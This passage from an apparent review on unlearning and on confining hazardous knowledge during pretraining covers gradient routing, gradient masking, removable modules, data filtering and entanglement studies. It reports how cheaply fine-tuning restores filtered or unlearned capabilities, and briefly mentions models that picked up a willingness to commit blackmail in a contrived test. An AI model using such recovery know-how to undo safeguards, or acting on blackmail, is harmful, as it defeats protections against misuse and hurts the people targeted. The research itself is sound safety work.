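The interventions so far all start from a finished model, where training has already stored the unwanted knowledge in whichever parameters lowered the loss. A developer who knows in advance what to remove can instead try to separate it during training, by setting aside some parameters, making the model learn the dangerous material mainly in those, and deleting them at the end. LACUNA confined personal data to chosen weights to test localization methods, but the methods in this section aim to produce a model that a developer could release.

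Data filtering, the main rival to these methods, leaves dangerous text out of the training data but requires good labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant text. Only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. Hazardous passages also occur inside harmless documents. The case for designated parameters therefore depends largely on how training handles target text that nobody has labeled.

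### Gradient routing

Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, in which the algorithm works back from the error to find out how each parameter should change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the forward pass as it is and block parts of the backward pass. They replace a layer's activations $a$ with

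$$a' = m\,a+(1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a)$$

where $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but passes no gradient back. The two terms always add up to $a$, so the prediction doesn't change. Where the mask $m$ is 1, learning proceeds as usual. Where it is 0, the error sends no signal back through that activation. The developer can choose a different mask for each kind of text, or even for each token.

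To make a capability removable, Cloud and colleagues use a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Before training, add extra neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train on all the data. On selected tokens in the target texts, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes to below zero, so that the extra neurons do most of the learning.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

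Cloud and colleagues tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was all stories mentioning a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the data. When they labeled only some of these stories, the procedure raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, even after they retrained the models on 64 such stories. With complete labels, filtering resisted retraining best, and the procedure was no more robust than RMU, the method that adds noise on hazardous topics, after they corrected for the procedure's general damage to the model. That damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

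### Why unlabeled text follows the labeled text

Cloud and colleagues call the advantage under partial labeling *absorption*. In their explanation, labeled forest stories create features in the extra neurons that are useful for forest stories in general. These neurons are also active when the model reads an unlabeled forest story, and they improve its predictions. Less error remains, so training puts less pressure on the other neurons to learn the same features.

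The usual training loss determines the size of this effect. If the model gives the right next token a probability $p$, the gradient on that token's score has size $1-p$. If the extra neurons raise the probability of "tree" in an unlabeled story from 0.1 to 0.9, that gradient shrinks from 0.9 to 0.1, and the rest of the network gets a training signal only about a ninth as strong.

Absorption can extend beyond the labels. While training a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

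Absorption requires the designated neurons to be active on unlabeled text. DEMix, an earlier design, gives each domain its own expert and runs only one expert at a time. Unlabeled forest stories went to the general expert, which therefore had to learn about forests. Unless all the forest stories were labeled, deleting the forest expert did not make the model worse at them.

The same approach can separate behaviors. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach diamonds rather than ghosts in a small grid world. Only some episodes had a label showing which of the two the agent had reached. They routed the labeled episodes to a diamond module or a ghost module, and after training they relied on the diamond module. With 5% of episodes labeled, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels.

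Their largest test of removal gave a less clear result. In a 0.7-billion-parameter language model, they routed 20 tokens such as "virus" and "influenza" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After a short repair on web text and retraining on two of the biology papers, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology papers and 0.03 higher on web text. Some selective removal therefore survived, but it was visible only after the repair, and retraining on two papers is a weak attempt to recover the capability.

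### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues' method, Selective Gradient Masking, reduces this damage by training the rest of the model to work without the designated part. Before training, the developer designates a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer. The rules then depend on the label:

| Training text | Designated part during prediction | Parameters the text may change |
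|---|---|---|
| Labeled as target | On | Designated ones only |
| Labeled as safe | Off | All the others |
| Unlabeled | On | All |

At the end, the developer sets the designated parameters to zero. The model has already practiced predicting safe text without them.

Cloud and colleagues masked activations, which cuts off the signal to earlier layers and still lets target text change some weights outside the designated part. Shilov and colleagues instead compute every gradient normally, then set to zero the ones for weights that the text may not change. Their method gives control over which abilities share weights, so it is also useful for experiments on entanglement.

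The first experiment used a 64-million-parameter model trained on the same kind of children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to remove. The part of the model designated for Spanish was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. When 1% of the Spanish text had no label, masking gave a better retain–forget trade-off than filtering out the other 99%. But masking slowed the learning of English, and the final model was about as good at English as the filtered model had been after 80% of its training.

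To measure how much Spanish escaped into the rest of the network, Shilov and colleagues asked how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabeled, the masked model had read 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens but was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. The leakage rate was therefore

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.7\%$$

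The rate for filtering is 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The gradients support the absorption explanation, though not perfectly. Unlabeled Spanish text mostly changed the designated parameters. But the other parameters received updates of similar size from Spanish and English, so the low leakage must also depend on the direction of the updates. English and Spanish are also unusually easy to tell apart.

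Shilov and colleagues ran a harder test on English Wikipedia, using a 254-million-parameter model with biology as the target. Wikipedia's classifier gave each article only one topic, so articles on other subjects still contained plenty of biology. They compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

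At any given level of general performance, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also retained more medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the strictly filtered model did. Absorption would produce this combination, because the model could train on a medical article and store the biology in it mainly in the designated part. The masked model needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

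The researchers then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it matched an ordinary model's loss on biology:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

The whole corpus contained about 137 million biology tokens. Recovery took about two thirds of that amount after masking and a tenth after RMU. By this test, masking removes knowledge about as thoroughly as never training on labeled biology. The masked model's slightly lower general performance may explain part of its robustness. In later stages of fine-tuning, its progress matched that of a weakly filtered model that Shilov and colleagues had stopped training early, at the same general loss.

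All these results measure loss, because the models were too small for WMDP's questions to be meaningful. Shilov and colleagues also expect that an attacker could supply the missing information in the prompt, an attack that also works against models trained on filtered data.

### Four removable modules in one model

Companies may not want to delete a dual-use capability for everyone. A vaccine laboratory has good reasons to use a model that knows virology. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, therefore designed a model whose capabilities a company can switch on for some users and off for others. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds several small MLPs to each layer next to the main one, with one for each sensitive domain. The layer's output is

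$$h_{\text{out}}=E_1(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_{i=2}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the main MLP, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 or 0. With four modules there are $2^4=16$ possible configurations.

GRAM's rules are looser than those of Selective Gradient Masking. On virology text, the main MLP and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. Training on this text always updates the module, and updates the shared parameters with a set probability (50% in the main experiments). A higher probability makes the model better at virology but the module less cleanly separable. On general text, training occasionally switches on a random module so that general performance doesn't depend on which modules are active.

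Roland and colleagues measure performance by *compute ratio*. A model scores 0.5 if it is as good as an ordinary model was halfway through training, and 1 if it matches the finished one. They first tested a small model on children's stories, with four story topics as removable domains. These are the average scores, including scores on the removed topics after a short round of fine-tuning to recover them:

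| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible on the forget set. Its effect almost vanished after fine-tuning, while GRAM matched filtering on every measure. The scores on removed topics are high even for filtering because a story about aliens is mostly ordinary storytelling, which a model can learn from the other topics.

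The more realistic test trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. GRAM again came close to filtering, and fine-tuning again undid most of MaxEnt's effect. The main comparison covered five configurations, one with every module off and four with a single module on. GRAM produced all five from one training run, while filtering needed five runs. Switching on all four modules together also worked, even though the model had never trained that way. Filtering would need sixteen runs to cover every combination of the four subjects.

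A simpler method did nearly as well. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) for each domain. The frozen model never learns from the labeled sensitive text, so removing an adapter is as safe as filtering. But combining several adapters made performance worse, which didn't happen with GRAM's modules. GRAM also removed domains more thoroughly when half the training data had no labels, scoring 0.60 on the removed domains, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Those labels were missing at random, though, whereas a real classifier probably misses particular kinds of documents. Roland and colleagues say that GRAM still needs testing on such errors.

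They also trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, always keeping general text and virology. GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout. As models grew, both methods fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed domains, and fine-tuning recovered less. These measures are relative, and Roland and colleagues point out that in absolute terms the bigger models are still better at the removed capabilities than the smaller ones. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters did not fit the trend, which they attribute to its settings.

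The growing resistance to fine-tuning is also partly a result of how the test was designed. The attack always used about half a million tokens per domain, while the training data grew with the model. If every model was trained on 20 general tokens per parameter, as the 800-million-parameter model was, the attack used a fifth as much text on each domain as the smallest model's original training, but only 0.2% as much as the largest model's. Someone attacking a larger model would presumably use more data.

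Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would survive instruction tuning and safety training, or whether it would hold in frontier models. They accept that if a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate the two. They say a production version of GRAM would take considerable engineering, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used it in its production models.

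### Leaving the data out

Filtering the training data is simpler than most of these methods. In *Deep Ignorance*, the best-known test, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dual-use biology before training 6.9-billion-parameter models. General abilities didn't suffer, scores on questions related to biological threats were low, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Earlier attempts to make models resist tampering had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

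In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. This cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, and preserved useful abilities. Filtering can therefore be selective but incomplete, presumably because some of the information gets through the filter or can be inferred from the remaining data.

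### Adding suppression to filtering

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with 113 million to 1 billion parameters on educational web pages, using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They used a classifier to rank the pages by medical content and removed the top 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed pages.

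Ordinary training continues between the gradient ascent steps and can repair much of the damage they do to other abilities. Training algorithms adjust each step using running averages of earlier gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi had to keep separate averages for ordinary training and suppression. In the smallest model, the loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.6 when the two processes shared averages and by 0.57 when they did not.

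To test durability, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Parameters | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression (DETER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
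| 1 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, recovering the capability took about 20 times as many tokens after suppression as after filtering. But the 2.09 million tokens needed after suppression are only 0.01% of the model's training data, so the increase would make little difference to an attacker.

Suppression also worsened performance in biology, the closest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep. For the largest model, loss on correct answers to biology questions rose by 0.59 relative to the unfiltered model, compared with 0.44 with filtering alone. Loss rose by 0.16 instead of 0.03 on general questions, and by 4.09 instead of 1.27 on medical questions, so the effect was still quite selective.

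The result complicates the use of data-filtered models as the standard for removal. A model trained with DETER is harder to teach medicine than a model trained on less medical text. It can't contain less medical knowledge in any ordinary sense, so suppression must have arranged its weights in a way that obstructs learning. It is unclear whether this obstacle would survive a different attack, because Glarou and Jaggi tested only fine-tuning. RMU also looked strong until researchers found the direction it relied on.

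### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Some biological models learn from proteins, which are chains of amino acids, instead of text. A protein language model learns to fill in amino acids hidden during training. Wei, Siegel and Henderson note in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that developers of open biological models rely on filtering to keep data on dangerous pathogens out of training.

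Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested data filtering as a safeguard on models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their filters ranged from removing proteins of human-infecting viruses to removing all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the data. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins but left their predictions of other proteins almost unchanged.

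Excluding viral proteins from the training data had a larger effect on larger models. One test scored predictions of which mutations would damage a protein by their correlation with laboratory measurements. As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model but only 0.071 for the model trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both. Most of the loss on viral proteins came from retroviruses, the family the unfiltered models predicted best, while predictions for the influenza family hardly changed.

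Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored nearly all of the lost capability. The largest model was the most expensive to fine-tune, taking 12 to 20 hours on one H100 graphics processor and costing $47 to $79. The UK AI Security Institute, where several members of the team work, describes the safeguard as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

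Maiwald and colleagues restored some of the filtered model's lost ability by fine-tuning it on laboratory measurements of *non-viral* proteins. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model, although the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. The filtered model had never trained on viral proteins, so the recovery must have come from new learning rather than hidden knowledge.

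### Why the durability results differ

O'Brien and colleagues present filtering as resistant to tampering, while Maiwald and colleagues find that it isn't durable. The figures for how much fine-tuning it takes to undo filtering also seem wildly inconsistent:

| Study | Parameters | What fine-tuning had to restore | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Prediction of medical papers | 0.1 million |
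| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Prediction of biology articles | 85–92 million |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | Answers about biological threats | Up to about 300 million |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Prediction of viral proteins | About 0.8–1.3 billion |

The last figure is the reported computation converted into tokens, using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. By this measure, the protein model was the *hardest* to restore. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 13 exaFLOPs ($10^{18}$ operations each) by the same estimate, close to the 14 to 24 needed to restore the largest protein model. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that undoing *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data.

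So the two studies disagree mainly about what to compare their results with. Filtering is much harder to reverse than unlearning, which a few hundred training steps can undo, but anyone who can rent a graphics processor for a day can still reverse it. In the protein models, the training needed to reverse filtering rose with model size, because the gap to be closed grew faster than the models' speed of learning. If that trend continues, filtering could become a real obstacle in much larger models, but nobody has tested it there.

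The very low figure from Glarou and Jaggi probably has another cause. Their unfiltered model had learned from web pages, so it wasn't especially good at predicting medical papers either. A small amount of PubMed text can teach a model the style and common vocabulary of such papers, which may be enough to match the unfiltered model. Matching it on questions about particular facts is harder, since a model can't answer them from style alone.

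How easily fine-tuning restores a filtered capability also depends on what else the model has learned. Viral proteins obey the same chemistry as other proteins, so fine-tuning only has to adapt general knowledge to new protein families. Fine-tuning on up to 1.3 billion tokens restored the largest protein model's performance on viral proteins. That is about 0.4% of the 315 billion tokens it was trained on, whereas the filter had removed 4.8% of the data. Similarly, a filtered model that has learned ordinary biology needs less training to learn hazardous biology, whichever method kept the hazardous part out.

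Finally, these cost estimates leave out finding and preparing the data. This is easy for viral proteins because most are in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering out some virus families had little effect on a model's performance on others, which suggests that a model needs data on a family to perform well on it. Restricting access to the most dangerous data could therefore protect a filtered model better than filtering alone.

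### Choosing the target before training

All these methods require the developer to know the target before training begins. If someone discovers a new kind of misuse a month after release, the model has no module for it, and adding one would mean training again. The developer must also decide how many parameters to set aside and how strictly to confine the target. Cloud and colleagues found their results sensitive to such choices.

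Knowledge is also easier to target than behavior, because a developer can at least say which documents contain it. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers, often written by another model. Engels and Nanda report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) that removing the examples that show an unwanted behavior often fails to remove the behavior. They studied traits in Google's Gemini and the open model Olmo, including confusion about the date and a willingness to commit blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers eliminated these two traits, but dropping the prompts didn't. The traits evidently passed from the model that wrote the original answers through examples that didn't obviously show them. Engels and Nanda studied fine-tuning rather than pretraining, but a developer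 who can't identify the examples that teach a behavior can't filter them out or route them to a module.

These methods don't help models that have already been trained. Developers can add new knowledge to such a model with a LoRA adapter, but its existing knowledge is spread through weights that weren't set aside for it. Removing that knowledge requires either less reliable methods that work on the trained weights or compute-intensive distillation into a new network.

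## Whether shared structure causes the damage, and when it cannot be avoided

Interventions tend to damage whatever a model stores close to the target. This suggests that shared structure causes the damage but doesn't prove it, because knowledge stored close to the target usually also resembles it in subject and wording, and the model may have learned both at the same time. The cause could be the shared structure, the resemblance or the timing. To test whether it is shared structure, researchers have to vary how much structure the target shares with the model's other knowledge while keeping the data and the unlearning method fixed. Until September 2026, nobody had done this for unlearning.

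### Damage near the target

Some early evidence came from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that many later studies use. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned models on 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each, and then tried to remove some of them. They checked for damage at three distances from the forget set: other invented authors, real authors, and general facts. When they removed 5% of the invented authors from Llama-2-7B by gradient ascent with a retain term, answers about the other invented authors deteriorated sharply, answers about real authors suffered less, and answers about general facts hardly changed. They took this as a sign of "knowledge entanglement".

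The other invented authors suffered most, even though they were the only group the retain term protected. But distance may not be the reason, because the model learned all the invented authors in the same short round of fine-tuning and everything else in pretraining. Recent knowledge may be more fragile.

Later studies measured the distance between the model's internal representations of retained and forgotten examples. In *GONE* (2026), answer probabilities after unlearning differed by 10% between the quarter of retained facts most similar to the forget set and the least similar quarter. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also found more damage to retained examples whose representations were closer to the forget set. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) derives this pattern for linear models. As with overlapping keys in model editing, training on the forget set disturbs another input more when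 that input overlaps more with the forget set. Further training on the retain set can repair predictions on that set but leave other nearby inputs damaged, so a developer who tests only on the retain set may miss the damage.

Similarity doesn't always predict damage. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) studied what OLMo-1B forgot during ordinary fine-tuning. None of its similarity measures, including gradient overlap, had a correlation with forgetting above 0.1 in either direction. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) offers a possible reason. Moderately similar tasks interfere most, because they use the same features in conflicting ways, while very similar tasks can share features without conflict. A simple correlation could miss interference that rises and then falls as similarity increases.

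### Which forgotten facts leak

Entanglement might also affect how completely a model forgets the target. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested whether a fact's connections predict whether it survives unlearning. They built a graph of the characters, places and objects in the Harry Potter books, linking those that occur in the same chapter, and a similar graph of US senators from Wikipedia. They then scored each question $x$ by the entities it names:

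$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_{n}\text{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

Here $\text{freq}(n)$ is the number of times entity $n$ appears in the question, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of links from $n$ to the nearest central entity. A question with two central characters, each appearing once, scores 2. A question with only one character, two links from the nearest central entity, scores 0.72.

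Before unlearning, four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. Unlearning by training on generic answers instead of the real ones weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. Unlearning by gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing other predictions, made it negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, for both subjects in every model. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share parameters with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those parameters repeatedly.

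They also trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from the question's score, the unlearning method, the model's size and other details. The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.834, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one 83% of the time. This probably overstates how well entanglement predicts leaks, because a third of the data came from models before unlearning, and information about which models had undergone unlearning would already help the classifier considerably.

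To test causation, Shah and colleagues reworded questions to name more or fewer entities. Naming more entities raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 69% after the generic-answer method and lowered it from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent, as the correlations predicted. But among the questions chosen for this test, high-scoring ones were answered correctly more often than low-scoring ones before rewording, even after gradient ascent (37% against 13%), which doesn't fit the negative correlation. Rewording also leaves the network unchanged and may add hints to the question. The experiment shows that wording affects what leaks but can't show that sharing inside the network is the cause.

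### Six models with different amounts of entanglement

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models with 254 million parameters each on the same English Wikipedia text. The text contained about 3.7 billion tokens, 3.7% of them from biology articles. The models differed in how much of their training used Selective Gradient Masking, which makes a model learn labeled text mainly in designated parameters. One model never used it, and the others used it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. The researchers didn't delete the designated parameters afterwards or give the unlearning methods any information about them.

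They sorted the articles into biology, *adjacent* topics (medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment) and everything else, which served as the retain set. To measure entanglement between two groups, they took 1,024 passages from each and averaged the final-layer activations over each passage, so each group became a cloud of 1,024 points. They compared the clouds in three ways. The Variance Entanglement Score compares the spread within the clouds with the distance between them, and a lower score means less entanglement. Maximum mean discrepancy maps the points into a space where differences in the clouds' shapes also show up as differences in their averages, and measures the distance between those averages. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto 512 random directions and measures how far the points of one would have to move to match the other.

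By all three measures, biology separated from the rest as masking increased, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. As a control, Wybitul and colleagues compared the retain set with the adjacent topics, which masking treats alike. Those two groups also separated, but only a quarter to a third as much.

Wybitul and colleagues next applied three unlearning methods to every model, with four to six settings per method and five repetitions of each. Weighted gradient ascent concentrates on tokens that the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularization, developed by Siddiqui and colleagues, trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their starting values. RMU pushes the activations on the target topic toward a random direction. Wybitul and colleagues compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. The table shows how much more damage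 the fully entangled model suffered than the most disentangled models (at least 60% masking).

| Unlearning method | Damage to the retain set | Damage to adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times, with overlapping errors | Slightly more, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear difference |

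Adjacent topics are the harder test because they are closest to biology and none of the methods trained the model to preserve them. RMU did very little damage in any model, perhaps too little for differences on adjacent topics to show. Its retain-set results also included one exception, the model with 20% masking, which did as well as the most disentangled models. The evidence therefore comes mainly from weighted gradient ascent, where the models fell into the same two clusters by damage as by entanglement.

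This is the strongest evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage, since the data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models. Wybitul and colleagues accept that masking may also have changed properties of the models other than entanglement. Two such changes seem especially important. Masking concentrates biology in a small part of the network, so it also changes where the knowledge is located. It also switches that part off for 10% of the other articles, which trains the model to work without it. A useful control would apply the same masking to a random set of articles instead of biology. If those models also suffered less damage, learning to work without part of the network would explain some of the benefit.

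### Sharing that a task requires

Wybitul and colleagues' models learned from the same text but had different amounts of entanglement, so some sharing must depend on how a model happened to store what it learned, and different training can reduce it. Other sharing follows from what the developer wants the model to retain, and no training can remove it.

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Mount Everest is 8,849 meters high, but still know that K2 is 8,611 meters high and that Everest is 238 meters higher than K2. Anyone who gets both retained answers can add them to recover Everest's height. The developer can train the model not to state the height directly, but can't remove the information without giving up at least one of the two answers. This is true even if the model stores each fact separately, because recovering the height requires only the model's answers.

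*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a fact as *deeply* unlearned only if nobody can deduce it from the facts that remain, using a given set of rules. The smallest number of other facts that must be removed to achieve this is the least collateral damage any method can do. In the Everest example, that number is one. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) works backward from a target fact to choose which supporting facts to remove. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues similarly that a forgotten concept consists of simpler ones that the model needs elsewhere. Keeping these leaves the parts of the forgotten concept in place, but removing them damages permitted uses.

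Both kinds of sharing can produce the same retain–forget curve, so we can't tell from a poor trade-off which kind is responsible. If another method or model achieves a better trade-off, some of the original damage was avoidable. Roland and colleagues warn that GRAM may be unable to separate heavily overlapping capabilities, which matters most where the tasks themselves require the overlap.

### Tests on dual-use concepts

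Dual-use knowledge probably involves both kinds of sharing. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Ronchetti tried to separate harmful and legitimate uses by protecting the harmless requests closest to the harmful ones. The pairs of harmful and harmless requests came from *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark of concepts that aren't harmful in themselves but can serve harmful purposes. For example, a question about computer networks may come from someone protecting a firewall or someone trying to bypass it.

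Ronchetti ran the harmless requests through a model and found the main directions of their activations. With these directions as the columns of $V$, the method changes a weight matrix $W$ to

$$W'=W+\Delta W\,(I-VV^\top)$$

The update doesn't affect any activation $h$ that lies entirely along the protected directions, because $(I-VV^\top)h=0$. AlphaEdit's projection works the same way, but it protects a broad sample of facts instead of the target's neighbors. In the attention layers that Ronchetti edited, an average of 8% of the dimensions covered 95% of the variation on harmless requests, which seemed to leave plenty of room for unlearning.

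Ronchetti then used gradient ascent on hazardous cybersecurity text within the remaining directions. The table shows the results before and after for four models.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
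| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

Unlearning reduced Qwen's willingness to help with harmful requests with little effect on its other behavior, but Qwen kept almost all the knowledge that WMDP tests. SmolLM3 had almost never refused before unlearning, and it didn't start afterward. The method therefore seems to strengthen an existing tendency to refuse, as Ronchetti suggests. Only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge, and it lost nearly as large a share of its general knowledge. Its margin above the 25% expected from guessing fell by 77% on WMDP and 73% on MMLU.

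The other reported benefits are less certain. Ronchetti found that the models still complied with at least 99.6% of harmless requests, but the test counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance, correct or not. Granite passed even though its MMLU score had collapsed. The unlearned Qwen model also showed no recovery after 100 steps of retraining, but unlearning had lowered its WMDP score by only about one point, so there was little to recover.

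With this method, which changed only attention weights in the last quarter of each model, the line fell between willingness and knowledge. It may fall elsewhere with other methods. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the best combination removed most of the above-chance accuracy on cybersecurity questions, even after retraining, and barely affected MMLU scores. The tests may have missed damage to legitimate security knowledge, but losses as large as Granite's were evidently avoidable.

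Training can also create a failure to separate that the task doesn't require. Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, put one question that a model should have forgotten and one that it should still answer into the same prompt. Their score is

$$\text{SEPS}=\max(\text{RIS}-\text{FIS},\,0)$$

where RIS measures how well the model answers the retained question and FIS how well it answers the forgotten one. Perfect separation scores 1. After removing 1% of TOFU's authors, methods that simply make the forgotten answers unlikely or unpredictable scored between 0.02 and 0.04, and the best existing method scored 0.28. A single forgotten question often made the model fail on everything else in the prompt. Training on mixed prompts significantly improved the results, so the two questions were more separable than the earlier methods had made them. *RA$^2$* (2026) describes a similar weakness, in which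 models answer ordinary retained questions well but become unreliable when a harmless prompt mentions something close to the removed subject.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model both to refuse a hazardous question and to predict the hazardous answer, and reports that this makes refusals more selective. The approach may suit a company that keeps its weights private, but it deliberately leaves the dual-use knowledge in the model.

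### Unlearning without the retained data

Theorists have also tried to prove that some failures are unavoidable. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, consider a method that receives only the trained model and the data to delete. Its output should have nearly the same distribution as that of a model retrained without that data. When given nothing to delete, it should leave the model nearly unchanged. This second requirement rules out a method that ignores its input and always returns the same model.

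For some learners, no unlearning method can reliably match retraining if it is given only the model and the deletion request. For example, a learner might store only the smallest positive example in its data. A dataset with positive examples at 3, 5 and 9 and another with positive examples at 3, 8 and 9 both produce the model "3". If the example at 3 is deleted, retraining gives 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. The unlearning method receives the same model and request in both cases, so it can't reliably give the right answer for both.

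More generally, suppose that $k$ datasets produce the same model but have well-separated retraining results after the same deletion. Radić and colleagues prove that the unlearning error $\varepsilon$, a measure of the distance between the two distributions, must satisfy

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \log k+\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\log(1-u)$$

Here $\alpha>1$ is a parameter of the distance measure, and $u$ limits how often the method's output may be far from a model it should leave unchanged. The method must divide its output probability among $k$ separate targets, so at least one gets at most $1/k$.

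A learner can avoid the problem by storing more about its data. For the learner in the example, Radić and colleagues construct a case where the ordinary model holds $\log_2(N/n)$ bits of information about a dataset of $n$ examples drawn from $N$ possible values. Supporting exact deletion of up to $m$ examples takes at least $m$ times as many bits. If $N/n$ is 1,024 and $m$ is 100, the requirement rises from 10 bits to at least 1,000.

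The obstacle here is missing information rather than entanglement, so even a perfectly modular model could face it. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that use a retain set, and most methods tested on language models use one. It also requires the method to work for every possible dataset and deletion request. A developer who only wants to remove hazardous knowledge may not need to match a retrained model. Language models memorize much of their training data, and Radić and colleagues leave open whether a forget-only method could use that memorized data.

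### The cost of removing pretrained knowledge

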